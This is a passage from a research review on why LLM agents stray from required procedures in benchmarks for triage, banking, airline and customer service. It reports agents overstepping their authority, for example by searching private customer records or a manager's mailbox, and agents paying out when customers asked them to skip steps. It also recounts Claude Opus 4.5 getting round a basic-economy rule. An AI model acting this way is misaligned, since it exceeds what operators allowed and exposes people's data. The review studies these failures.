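| GPT-4o-mini alone | 78.4% |
| Similarity search alone, first result | 82.1% |
| Retrieval agent (both together) | 84.7% |
| Similarity search, right chart among the first three | 95.3% |
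| Similarity search, right chart among the first five | 97.7% |

The 95.29% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but the system follows only one chart and picks the right one 84.66% of the time. The researchers tested the decision agent on 37,200 written replies, some of them vague or off topic, and it handled 99.10% acceptably.

The chart comes first, so its error rate limits everything after it. If errors are independent, the chance that the system picks the right chart and then handles n replies correctly is

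0.8466 × 0.991ⁿ

For five replies, this is about 81%. Perfect navigation would raise it only to 84.7%. Picking the right chart 95.29% of the time, with navigation unchanged, would raise it to 91%. Chart choice therefore matters much more than navigation here, even though it happens only once per conversation.

A wrong chart doesn't always lead to wrong advice. The retrieval agent often confused charts for symptoms that patients mention together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and two such charts could both send the patient to the emergency department. The 81% is therefore how often the system would stay on the required pathway, and the share of patients who got suitable advice could be higher.

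The navigation score is also generous because a reply counted as handled acceptably if the system was unsure and stayed at the same question, even when it had misread the answer. With hesitant replies, the system moved on correctly only 23% of the time and otherwise nearly always stayed at the same question. Staying put is a sensible precaution in triage, but patients who often hedge would have to confirm many of their answers.

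Language models wrote all the complaints and replies, and the researchers tested each reply separately, paired with the question it answered, so the decision agent never had to work from a wrong chart. In live use, a patient on the wrong chart could still answer its questions clearly, and the system would continue to the end. The paper acknowledges that the system can't detect or recover from such an error and proposes showing patients the three closest charts as well as the recommended one. This could help, but the researchers haven't tested it with real patients. Real patients' complaints may also be harder to match to a chart. Accuracy was about 91% on complaints written by GPT-4o and 80% on those written by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which tended to be more generic.

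### Searching a bank's 698 documents

The latest release of τ-bench includes 97 banking tasks in which the agent starts without the bank's rules. The agent must search 698 documents for them while it talks to the simulated customer (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026, *τ-Knowledge*). It must also search for 51 of its tools, which appear only in the documents. A task needs 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average.

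In one task, a simulated customer named Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's protocol requires the agent to check the account's age and look for open disputes, replacement cards on order and any unpaid balance. The agent finds that Nakamura owes $75 and takes the payment. It must then check whether the bank has recently tried to keep Nakamura as a customer, ask why Nakamura wants to leave, and record the reason. If someone who has been a customer for at least two years objects to the fee, the agent should offer to waive it for a year. Nakamura qualifies but doesn't know about the waiver and won't ask for it.

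As *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes, software grades all but one of the tasks without an LLM judge. Shi, Zytek and colleagues ran the tasks with several kinds of search and also with exactly the necessary documents placed in the prompt. These are the success rates in a single attempt:

| Model | Documents supplied | Command-line search | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 18.3% |
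| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 11.6% | 8.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost 15 to 21 points when it had to search for documents, depending on the search method. With similarity search, it found only 57% of the documents it needed. But it still failed 60% of the tasks when it was given exactly those documents. For each of these models, most failures would have remained even with perfect retrieval.

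Putting all 698 documents in the prompt worked worse than searching. The best models completed about 12% of tasks that way, and GPT-5.2 with high reasoning did about twice as well with any of the search methods. The prompt always contained the right documents, so the models must have overlooked or misapplied them among the rest, and retrieval helps partly by leaving the rest out.

Here too, not every failed task was a deviation. Shi, Zytek and colleagues used language models to explain the failures and sorted the explanations into groups. About 14.5% involved complicated combinations of products, as when an agent recommended a savings account that didn't pay the highest interest. About 5% involved steps taken in the wrong order, such as requesting a higher credit limit while a dispute was still open, which leads to an automatic refusal. In another 4%, the agent believed a customer's claim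 without checking it. About 23% fell into a single group for inefficient searching and unfounded assumptions, which mixes poor retrieval with poor judgement.

Scores have risen quickly since the benchmark's release in March 2026. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, which develops τ-bench and sells customer-service agents, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5 when the model could choose its own search method, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. By December, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% and Grok 4.6 at 50.7%. The best models now do better while searching than any model did in March with the documents supplied. They still fail about half the tasks, and it is unclear how much of that is due to search because there appear to be no published results for these newest models with the documents supplied.

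Better searching explains some of the progress. According to Sierra, GPT-5.5 made fewer searches per task than GPT-5.2 (9.1 compared with 19.4), but its queries were more precise. It also searched again when the conversation changed, for example looking up the right escalation procedure when customers became frustrated, while weaker models kept to their original plan. An agent that never looks up the escalation rule will miss the escalation, however well it follows the documents it has. Better search won't prevent another error that many models made, which was to do everything the task required and then add something the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a replacement card order.

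### Breaking a rule that the agent has just read

Counting violations measures failure to follow the rules more directly. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated bank with a 40-section manual and gave 156 cases to four models that anyone can download. In one set-up, the prompt contained the whole manual. In another, the agent had to search the manual, and each search returned the two best-matching sections. The bank's tools carried out every action the agent requested, including forbidden ones.

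The agents broke a rule in 9.6% of conversations with the manual in the prompt and in 11.5% when they had to search it, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.10). The manual is only 1,746 words, much shorter than the documents in the τ-bench tasks, which probably explains why searching made so little difference. Searching seemed to affect some models more than others. The share of cases handled correctly fell from 90% to 82% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and rose from 85% to 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

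Huyut then separated the search conversations by whether the agent had retrieved a relevant section:

| Relevant section retrieved | Conversations | With a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 513 | 10.3% |
| No | 111 | 17.1% |

These rates work out to about 53 violations in conversations where the agent retrieved a relevant section and 19 in those where it didn't. Failed retrieval raises the risk, but nearly three-quarters of the violations happened after the agent had found a relevant rule. If the 111 conversations without a relevant section had matched the others' violation rate, there would have been only seven or eight fewer violations out of 72. This is a rough estimate, because the conversations where search failed may have been harder anyway, and some of the others may have needed more than one relevant section.

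Deadlines caused many of the violations. Customers may withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days of signing, and the agents had to work out from the dates whether the time had passed. They handled these withdrawal cases correctly only 67% of the time with the manual in the prompt and 71% with search. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so a model that reasons might count the days better. Ordinary code can count them without a model, which seems more promising than rewording the rule.

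### Changing the text or the control of the next step

Some comparisons change only what the model reads. Others also change who decides what happens next, so any gain could come from either. The most important ones sort like this:

| Comparison | What changes | Does control of the next step change? |
|---|---|---|
| Kopka and Feufel's three prompts | Wording, and whether the model writes an analysis | No |
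| Karov and colleagues' set questions and free reasoning | How the model reasons before deciding | No |
| τ-bench banking tasks, documents searched for or supplied | Retrieval | No |
| Huyut's manual, in the prompt or searched | Retrieval | No |
| *PolicyGuide*'s graph in the agent's own prompt | Added text | No |
| JourneyBench's single prompt and controller | Instructions and available tools | Yes, software picks the next node |
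| Sword Health's single prompt and Arbor | Retrieval of one node's edges, stored position and separate calls | Yes, software limits the choice |

Because of the last two rows, the large gains from Arbor and the JourneyBench controller are not evidence that retrieval or wording helps. The flowchart system also has software that controls each move, but its evaluation compared only ways of choosing the chart and did not test navigation without that control.

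*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to both prompt wording and document retrieval on the τ-bench banking tasks. Five models received either the standard prompt or the same prompt with about 4,600 tokens of written procedure on the order of banking operations, the structure of a conversation and how to search. A third version put the agent under a state machine, an external controller that moves through fixed phases and offers only the tools for the current one. Each version ran on every task twice, once with the documents supplied and once with similarity search.

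On average, the written procedure made no difference to the success rate, and the state machine lowered it for four of the five models. However, the effect of the written procedure differed between the two ways of getting documents. Lim and colleagues compared the standard agent with the one given the written procedure on tasks where only one of them succeeded. The agent with the written procedure succeeded on 42.4% of these tasks when the documents were supplied and 62.7% when they were retrieved by similarity search, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016).

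The likely reason is that the written procedure repeats some of what the documents contain, such as the rule about settling disputes before requesting a higher credit limit. This helps an agent whose search missed the rule but adds clutter for one that already has it. So although only the text changed, part of the benefit comes from supplying information that the search missed. A company whose agent searches a large set of documents could reasonably put the most important procedures in the prompt. Testing this first would be sensible, since adding the graph to the prompt made *PolicyGuide*'s agent less reliable on retail tasks.

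The written procedure reduced changes made without verifying the customer's identity, but only for models that often made such changes. The state machine was meant to prevent them, but it checked for verification when the agent entered the phase for making changes, so an agent that the software had placed in the wrong phase could get past the check. Lim and colleagues then attached the same check to the tools that make the changes. None of the 467 changes in that test went through without verification, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

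## Explanations for why agents leave the pathway

A check built into a tool can stop an agent from changing an account before it has verified the customer, but it doesn't reveal why the agent tried to. Five explanations come up repeatedly in research on language models, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buried instructions: models use material in long inputs less reliably | More deviations as the input grows, and fewer when the rules appear again near the end | Controlled comparisons, mostly on other tasks |
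| Overload: one call has to find the position, judge the conditions and write the reply | Fewer deviations when separate calls do these jobs with the same text | Comparisons that also changed other things |
| Lost position: the model infers its position from the conversation | Early mistakes cause later ones, and a correct record of the position helps | Controlled comparisons, mostly on other tasks |
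| Eagerness to help: training pulls the model towards granting requests | Deviations mostly favour what the customer wants | Correlation and plausibility |
| Outcome-only rewards: training and testing reward the final result | Agents mostly skip steps that don't affect the result | Measured for testing, plausible for training |

### Instructions buried in a long input

The best-known evidence for buried instructions as an explanation is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which varied the position of the document containing an answer among irrelevant documents. Models did worst when that document was in the middle and better when it was near the beginning or end, according to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024).

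This weakness has mostly disappeared in large models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 20 documents per question. Moving the right document changed GPT-5.2's score in English by at most 2.1 points, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. The smallest model's score changed by 6.8 points. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the weakness comes from the architecture and exists before training, but its measurements cover only the first 100 training steps. Later training seems to overcome most of the weakness.

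Models lose much more accuracy when the task itself is in the middle of a long input than when a fact is. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed maths problems in the middle of inputs of about 8,000 tokens. One Qwen model solved 4% and Kimi K2.5 solved 40%. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models within four percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who always put the question last. A step in an SOP is something to do, so it is probably more like the maths problem than a fact.

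A model can also find the right text and still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant text to multiple-choice problems to bring them to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still reproduce 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy fell by 24%. Adding 30,000 blank spaces instead lowered Claude 3.5's score by 68 points and GPT-4o's by one. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a similar gap in dialogue, where a model can repeat a rule without following it. Both findings fit the behavior of Huyut's bank agents, which often broke rules they had just retrieved.

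Another version of the explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) reports that in LLaMA2-7B, an older model, the system prompt's share of attention dropped from one turn to the next. The researchers acknowledge that this drop accompanied drift but wasn't shown to cause it.

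Xiang (2026) measured the fading more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by the same text, and tracked how much the models' internal states still differed after t tokens of that text. In trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, making the text ten times as long reduces the difference to about a quarter. When Xiang increased the models' attention to their instructions, the models followed the instructions more often, which is evidence that attention affects compliance, but they also started echoing the instructions.

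Some rules in a prompt lose their effect much faster than others as a conversation gets longer, although fading attention should weaken them all. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance. If other models behave this way, the weakening of rules over a conversation explains forbidden actions and unauthorised promises better than it explains skipped steps.

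The age of an instruction may also matter more than the length of the conversation. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed users' constraints less reliably over 50 turns, but their accuracy returned to its starting level when new constraints replaced the old ones, even though the conversation was still long. This agrees with the IntentFlux control, in which extra turns alone did little harm.

### One call with several jobs

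SAGE's agents often classified the customer correctly and then chose the wrong action, as the overload explanation predicts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) seems to show overload more directly. Five models were told to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, all of which software could check. With 80 rules, no model ever followed them all.

Small chances of breaking each rule compound, so a model would rarely follow all 80 even without overload. Showing overload requires evidence that the same rule is broken more often as other rules are added. This is hard to tell from the essay results because the mix of easy and hard rules changed with the number of rules. A required pathway is also less demanding than the essay task in one way, since most of its rules don't apply at any given turn.

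Dividing the work between several model calls has helped in some tests, including those of Sword Health's triage tree and *PolicyGuide*'s telecom tasks. But both controllers also stored the current position in the pathway, and *PolicyGuide*'s second model helped much less without that record. In Dennis and colleagues' test on short procedures, the controller with extra calls did worse than a single prompt.

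Dividing the work badly can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stay within their authority while doing tasks such as writing emails and managing cloud services. In runs that stayed within bounds, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 94% of tasks with ordinary tool calling, but only 23% when one part of the system planned and another acted. Overload therefore remains a reasonable explanation that has not been cleanly tested.

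### A position inferred from the conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that early mistakes persist. It tested 15 models on tasks such as maths problems, database queries and tool calls, with each instruction split into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. The average score fell from about 90% with the whole instruction to 65% when it was split this way. With all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop.

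The models tended to guess missing details, give a full answer too early, and then build on it. Restating everything the user had said so far at every turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when it received the whole instruction at once. The model's own wrong answers remained in the conversation alongside the restated information.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether those answers cause the harm. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a seventh of what the models had lost by receiving the instruction in pieces. In a smaller sample, placeholders as long as the original replies raised scores just as much, so the gain did not come from shortening the history.

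The average effect was small, but the effects on individual task types were large in both directions. Tool-call tasks gained 0.223, while coding tasks lost 0.133, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful code. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change fixed 51% of failures but caused 15% of successes to fail. Of these tasks, tool calls most resemble customer service, so persistent mistakes may matter more in customer service than the average suggests.

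*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) separated the effect of the number of steps from that of input length. Nine models carried out up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances, where a mistake in one could affect later ones. Success declined at about the same rate whether the operations arrived one per turn or all in one message. Trimming the history and carrying forward a short record of the state made the decline steeper. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. These results suggest that errors build up over dependent steps and that input length is not the main cause of the decline. They also suggest that a stored record can hurt performance if it leaves out something the model needs.

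*StateGate* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for storing the agent's position in the pathway outside the model. Suppose a model follows any one rule with probability q, and q falls towards zero as the input grows. If m rules apply independently, the model follows all of them with probability qᵐ. Software that checks the rules itself avoids this decline. But the paper assumes that q falls without demonstrating it, and in many controllers a language model still judges whether the conversation meets each condition.

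Some of the drop in long conversations may have other causes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models misread what the user wants, and report that a method aimed at this problem significantly reduces the drop. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, including in the model that plays the customer in τ-bench.

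The cases in healthcare and customer service only partly support the explanation that earlier mistakes persist. Sword's single-prompt agents often chose the wrong node although a clinician had conducted all the earlier turns, so agents may have difficulty inferring their position in the pathway even without earlier mistakes. The triage models that anchored on the chief complaint were affected in the same way when it came last, so their anchoring may not come from holding on to an early judgment. SAGE's agents start afresh every turn, so their late decline is little evidence that mistakes persist.

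### Training to be helpful

The most direct evidence on eagerness to help comes from Cao, Zeng and colleagues' 648 tasks, each of which has a legitimate route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs. It could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. These are the results for seven of the 13 models:

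| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped its authority | Completed the task without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

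Models that completed more tasks generally overstepped more. Overstepping was rarely necessary, since at least one run completed the task without it in 86% of the tasks analysed. It also didn't help much with completing tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed about 92% of tasks when it overstepped and 94% when it didn't.

The association is weaker evidence about training than it may seem. A model that barely acts has little chance to overstep, which probably accounts for Llama-4-Maverick's low rate. Six models completed 90% to 93% of tasks but overstepped at rates from 43% to 61%, so something other than ability must also matter. The researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B overstepped. This selection probably raised the rate for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was the highest, and it means none of these rates apply to ordinary work.

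The most common fault was collecting data that the task didn't require, which suggests excessive thoroughness more than a willingness to give in. Other agents did give in, such as the airline agents that paid when customers politely asked them to skip the usual steps. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy, a tendency to please that reward-based training can encourage, may add to the effect of fading attention.

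On SOPBench's bank cases, a clearer version of the procedure led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to refuse many more of the requests it should have refused, which suggests that the tendency to grant requests is not very strong. Chatbots that send patients with minor complaints to a doctor don't fit a simple tendency to grant requests either. None of these studies compares the same model before and after training for helpfulness, so the role of such training is plausible but untested.

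### Rewards for the final result

Tests that score only the outcome hide omitted steps. A developer who checked only the final record would have had no reason to correct the false passes in CXBench or the near misses in the airline tests.

It's harder to show that training on outcomes causes the omissions, because none of these studies examines how a developer rewarded a model during training. One of Yu and colleagues' comparisons also counts against this explanation. GPT-5.4's advantage over the much older GPT-4o-mini was mostly in following the process. If developers had rewarded only final results, the improvement should have appeared mainly in the outcomes. Perhaps they also rewarded instruction-following, or perhaps general ability improves both process and outcomes.

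### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Buried instructions and a lost position both predict more deviations in long conversations, and both predict that a controller like Arbor will help. A test could separate them by stopping the same conversations at the same points and giving the model different additions to its input:

1. One version repeats the whole procedure at the end, without saying which step comes next.
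2. Another states the correct position by number but leaves the procedure where it was.
3. A control adds unrelated text of the same length.

If buried instructions are the main problem, repeating the procedure near the end of the input should help most. If the model has lost its place, giving it the current step number should help, even though the rule is still far back in the input. Researchers could test for overload by adding a separate call that chooses the next step from exactly the same text. They could also test whether mistakes persist by putting a wrong step early in the conversation and counting how often the model returns to the pathway.

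Eagerness to help and outcome-only rewards could each explain why an agent on the bank call would file the dispute but skip the notice. To distinguish them, a test should vary whether the required step blocks the customer's request. Asking for an ID number the customer doesn't have blocks it, while mentioning a postal address doesn't. An agent that is too eager to help should mostly skip the blocking steps, especially when the customer presses, while an agent trained only on outcomes should skip the harmless notice too. CXBench's missing notices fit outcome-only rewards better, and the airline's improper payments fit eagerness better, so both could contribute.

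A developer could test the training explanations more decisively by training two copies of the same model, rewarding one only for the final record and the other for both the record and the required steps. Testing both copies on unfamiliar procedures would show whether any difference in their behavior extends beyond the procedures used in training.

### Whether stronger models remove the problem

A simpler explanation is that deviations are ordinary errors that will disappear as models improve, and a good deal of evidence supports it. The best models now complete almost all of τ²-bench's telecom tasks, and a document's position now has only a small effect in large models. In Li and colleagues' replay study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 when it received instructions in pieces, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search documents,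 and at least one kept nearly all its single-turn performance.

Training can also reduce or eliminate the performance loss when instructions arrive in pieces, without a larger model. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to respond to such instructions as if they had been given all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance.

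Model size alone predicts performance less reliably. In SAGE, the logic score of the Qwen2.5 models rose from 55.2 to 66.5 between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), but the 72-billion-parameter version scored 65.5. Mittal found that accuracy per step rose with size but never reached 100% on any non-trivial task, which makes failure almost certain in a long enough procedure. The models were old, though, and a very accurate model may rarely fail on a pathway of only 20 steps.

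Stronger models' scores can also fall further as a conversation continues. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 by the third turn, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. GPT-5 still scored higher at that point, but its larger drop is a reason to test whole conversations.

Some deviations may increase with ability, which is the best argument against waiting for stronger models. Cao and colleagues found the most overstepping among models that completed the most tasks, and the model that completed the most BABA-Bench cases still often broke rules. Stronger models will probably make fewer errors in finding rules and tracking a conversation, but there is much less evidence that they will stop exceeding their authority. Cao and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

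## What the figures measure and what live services show

Published failure rates for these agents range from about 1% to well over half, and much of the spread comes from what each test counts. The table compares the main tests, using results for agents without an external controller:

| Test | Unit | What counts as a failure | Customer | Grader | Models | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
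| Sword Health's triage tree | Turn | Finishing on a node other than the one annotators marked | Real patients, in recorded conversations | Annotators' answers | Eight, including GPT-5 | Wrong on 41.2% of turns |
| JourneyBench | Conversation | Tool calls outside the expected sequence, or with wrong values | GPT-4o | Code | Four from 2024 | GPT-4o scored 0.564 out of 1 |
| SAGE | Turn | Wrong action for the customer's situation | A language model | Three LLM judges and code | 27 | Wrong on 58.3% of turns |
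| CXBench | Run of a task | Any missed requirement in a run with the right outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | Code and an LLM judge | Seven, including GPT-5.4 | 55.5% of runs |
| τ-bench, retail | Task, attempted eight times | Wrong final record, or figures not given to the customer | A language model | Code | GPT-4o | Over 75% of tasks failed at least once |
| *PolicyGuide*'s telecom process check | Run with the right outcome | Required step missing or out of order | GPT-4.1 | Two researchers' list of steps | GPT-5.4 | 51 of 79 runs |
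| ChatGPT Health test | Response | Less urgent care than physicians had set | Written cases, no conversation | Physicians' answers | ChatGPT Health | 52% of emergency responses |

An average of these rates would be meaningless because the units differ. Suppose an agent holds 100 conversations of ten turns each and makes one wrong turn in each of 40 conversations. It fails on 4% of turns and in 40% of conversations. If every conversation has the same 60% chance of going right, the agent will get the same request right four times in a row only 13% of the time, so it will fail at least once in four attempts 87% of the time. A researcher could report a failure rate of 4%, 40% or 87% for the same behaviour.

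The mix of cases affects the reported rate as much. Suppose an agent deviates in 5% of ordinary calls and 50% of calls where a tool fails. A test with equal numbers of both would give a rate of 27.5%, while a company where tools fail in one call out of twenty would see about 7%. Researchers reasonably include many difficult cases because easy ones reveal little, but this makes their overall rates a poor estimate of how often agents deviate on a normal day.

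The tests also differ in the information they gave the agent. ChatGPT Health had no pathway to follow, and some CXBench agents probably lacked facts they needed. Comparisons within a single test, such as the same model with and without a controller, avoid most of these problems and are more useful. A shared test would also help. Shi and colleagues hope SAGE will become a standard test for customer-service agents, and say it can be configured for other industries. But SAGE has the agent name an action without carrying it out, so it would miss many of the failures the other tests found.

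### Faulty tasks and answer keys

Simulated customers sometimes invent details, as in JourneyBench, and judges misread transcripts, as in CXBench. The tasks can also be wrong. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults, which Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and some tasks ask for flights on dates that have already passed. The worst faults for measuring deviation are answer keys that contradict the policy, because an agent must break the policy to pass. For example, a key may require the agent to cancel a flight that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel.

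Faulty tasks don't explain all the failures. On the 26 tasks left after Princeton removed the faulty ones, the 13 agents on its leaderboard completed between 32% and 83%.

The faults also affect some models more than others. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks in τ²-bench and published both sets of scores in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document that accompanied the model's release:

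| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored the same on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. The corrections also eliminated Sonnet 4.5's seven-point lead over Opus 4.1. Anthropic had an interest in corrections that raised its own models' scores, but it submitted the corrections to the benchmark's developers, who could check them.

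*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, suggests that a task may be bad if two experts working independently would not reach the same verdict on it. It also says that when a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable. This second rule gives reason to check many of the tasks in CXBench. Across seven models, Yu and colleagues recorded eight successes in banking, six in government benefits and three in healthcare. Each field has 20 tasks, so at least 12 banking tasks, 14 benefits tasks and 17 healthcare tasks had no successes. Seven attempts are too few to prove that a task is broken, but someone should try to complete these tasks by hand before blaming the agents.

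### A test of the tests

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an IBM Research study (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, August 2026), looks for such problems systematically by using LLM judges to inspect the tasks, without running any agents on them. The judges score from 1 to 10 how well each task's expected behaviour fits the customer's request, and how well it fits the policy. They also list the policy rules that the request would break. The researchers use these lists to calculate the number of violations per task and the share of rules that at least three tasks test.

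To validate the scores, the researchers deliberately damaged some benchmarks. As they raised the share of tasks with swapped expected behaviours from 20% to 80%, the first score fell steadily. When they judged airline tasks against the shop's policy, the policy scores fell sharply. One person also rated 50 tasks, and the judges' scores correlated moderately with those ratings (Kendall's τ between 0.32 and 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings).

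The researchers then scored the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, a later release that had already fixed earlier faults:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected behaviour fits the request (1–10) | 3.50 | 4.54 |
| Expected behaviour fits the policy (1–10) | 5.28 | 3.80 |
| Violations requested per task | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Share of rules tested by at least three tasks | 31% | 46% |

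The first two rows look worse than they are because τ³-bench's answer keys mostly give only the final result, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation, and the judges deduct points for every required step the key leaves out. The two judges also disagree about which of the two scores is lower. The last two rows are more informative. By GPT-5.4's count, at least 40% of the tasks contain no forbidden request, and more than half the rules come up in fewer than three tasks. An agent could therefore break many of those rules in live use even if its airline score was high.

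CXBench may have a similar gap. Agents never broke 18 of its 53 fixed rules. They may reliably follow those 18, or the tasks may never have made them hard to follow.

### Policies with more than one reading

All of these tests assume that a correct answer exists, but real policies are often vaguer. Amazon, for example, accepts returns of most items in "unused condition", which leaves it unclear whether a customer can return a blender after switching it on once and wiping it clean. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that contains 40 return requests built around gaps like this in Amazon's policy. It combines each request with ten customer personalities to make 400 scenarios, which were run with GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen3.6 model. A conversation could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal and a transfer to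 a person.

All four models reached the same result in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different result in 13.3%. Some of this disagreement is random. When the researchers reran each model on a sample of 98 scenarios, two runs of the same model agreed 45% of the time on average, ranging from 29% for gpt-oss-120b to 70% for GPT-4.1. Pairs of models from different companies agreed 27% of the time. The simulated customer's wording also changed between runs, which accounts for some of the variation.

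Two people marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests without seeing any of the models' answers, and they also disagreed substantially. A benchmark that accepted only one outcome for such requests would record deviations where a reasonable employee might have done the same.

A company still has reason to worry if its agent refunds one customer and refuses the next for the same return. The main remedy is to fill the gaps in the policy. When Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agents a clear rule for each gap, the average score for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Instructions about tone can also change who gets a refund. In all four models, agents told to be very helpful refused fewer returns than agents told to be direct.

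### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

The best-known dispute over a deviation comes from the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. The correct response in the answer key is to refuse such changes. During Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. In some runs, it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the dates the customer wanted. In others, it used a separate rule allowing cabin changes to upgrade the customer to economy, where flight changes are allowed, and then changed the flight. One customer needed to travel after a death in the family, and the model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning before it looked for a solution. The benchmark marked these runs as failures.

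Anthropic has expressed both views. Its launch announcement, quoted by dave-engineer (2025) in *claude opus 4.5 system card*, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)". *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says the model found a better solution for the user. Anthropic's system card is more critical, describing the result as one that "the policy was designed to prevent" and treating the behaviour as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi asks whom the model was aligned to, which is a fair question because the customer and the airline wanted different things.

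Whether this is a deviation should probably depend on what happens to the fare. Suppose basic economy costs $150 and economy costs $220. If the customer pays the extra $70, changes the flight and keeps the economy seat, the airline has sold a changeable ticket at its usual price, and it is hard to see what rule or purpose the agent has violated. The system card adds that the model sometimes considered downgrading the customer afterwards. If the airline then refunds the $70, the customer has changed a basic economy flight for free, and the rule against doing so has had no effect. That looks like a deviation, even though every step was allowed.

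Cancelling and rebooking is also less clear-cut than the answer key suggests. One customer brief in the original τ-bench tells the customer to ask for this if a change isn't possible. An agent that offers it has done nothing unusual if the policy allows the cancellation.

The behaviour stopped when Anthropic added wording that ruled out every route to a change, so a company that objects to such solutions can prevent them by stating the purpose of the rule. Anthropic also advises against using the airline tasks to compare models or measure how well they follow policies. That advice applies to some widely quoted scores, including those on the leaderboard where Claude Fable 5 came first.

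### A Parkinson's chatbot in public use

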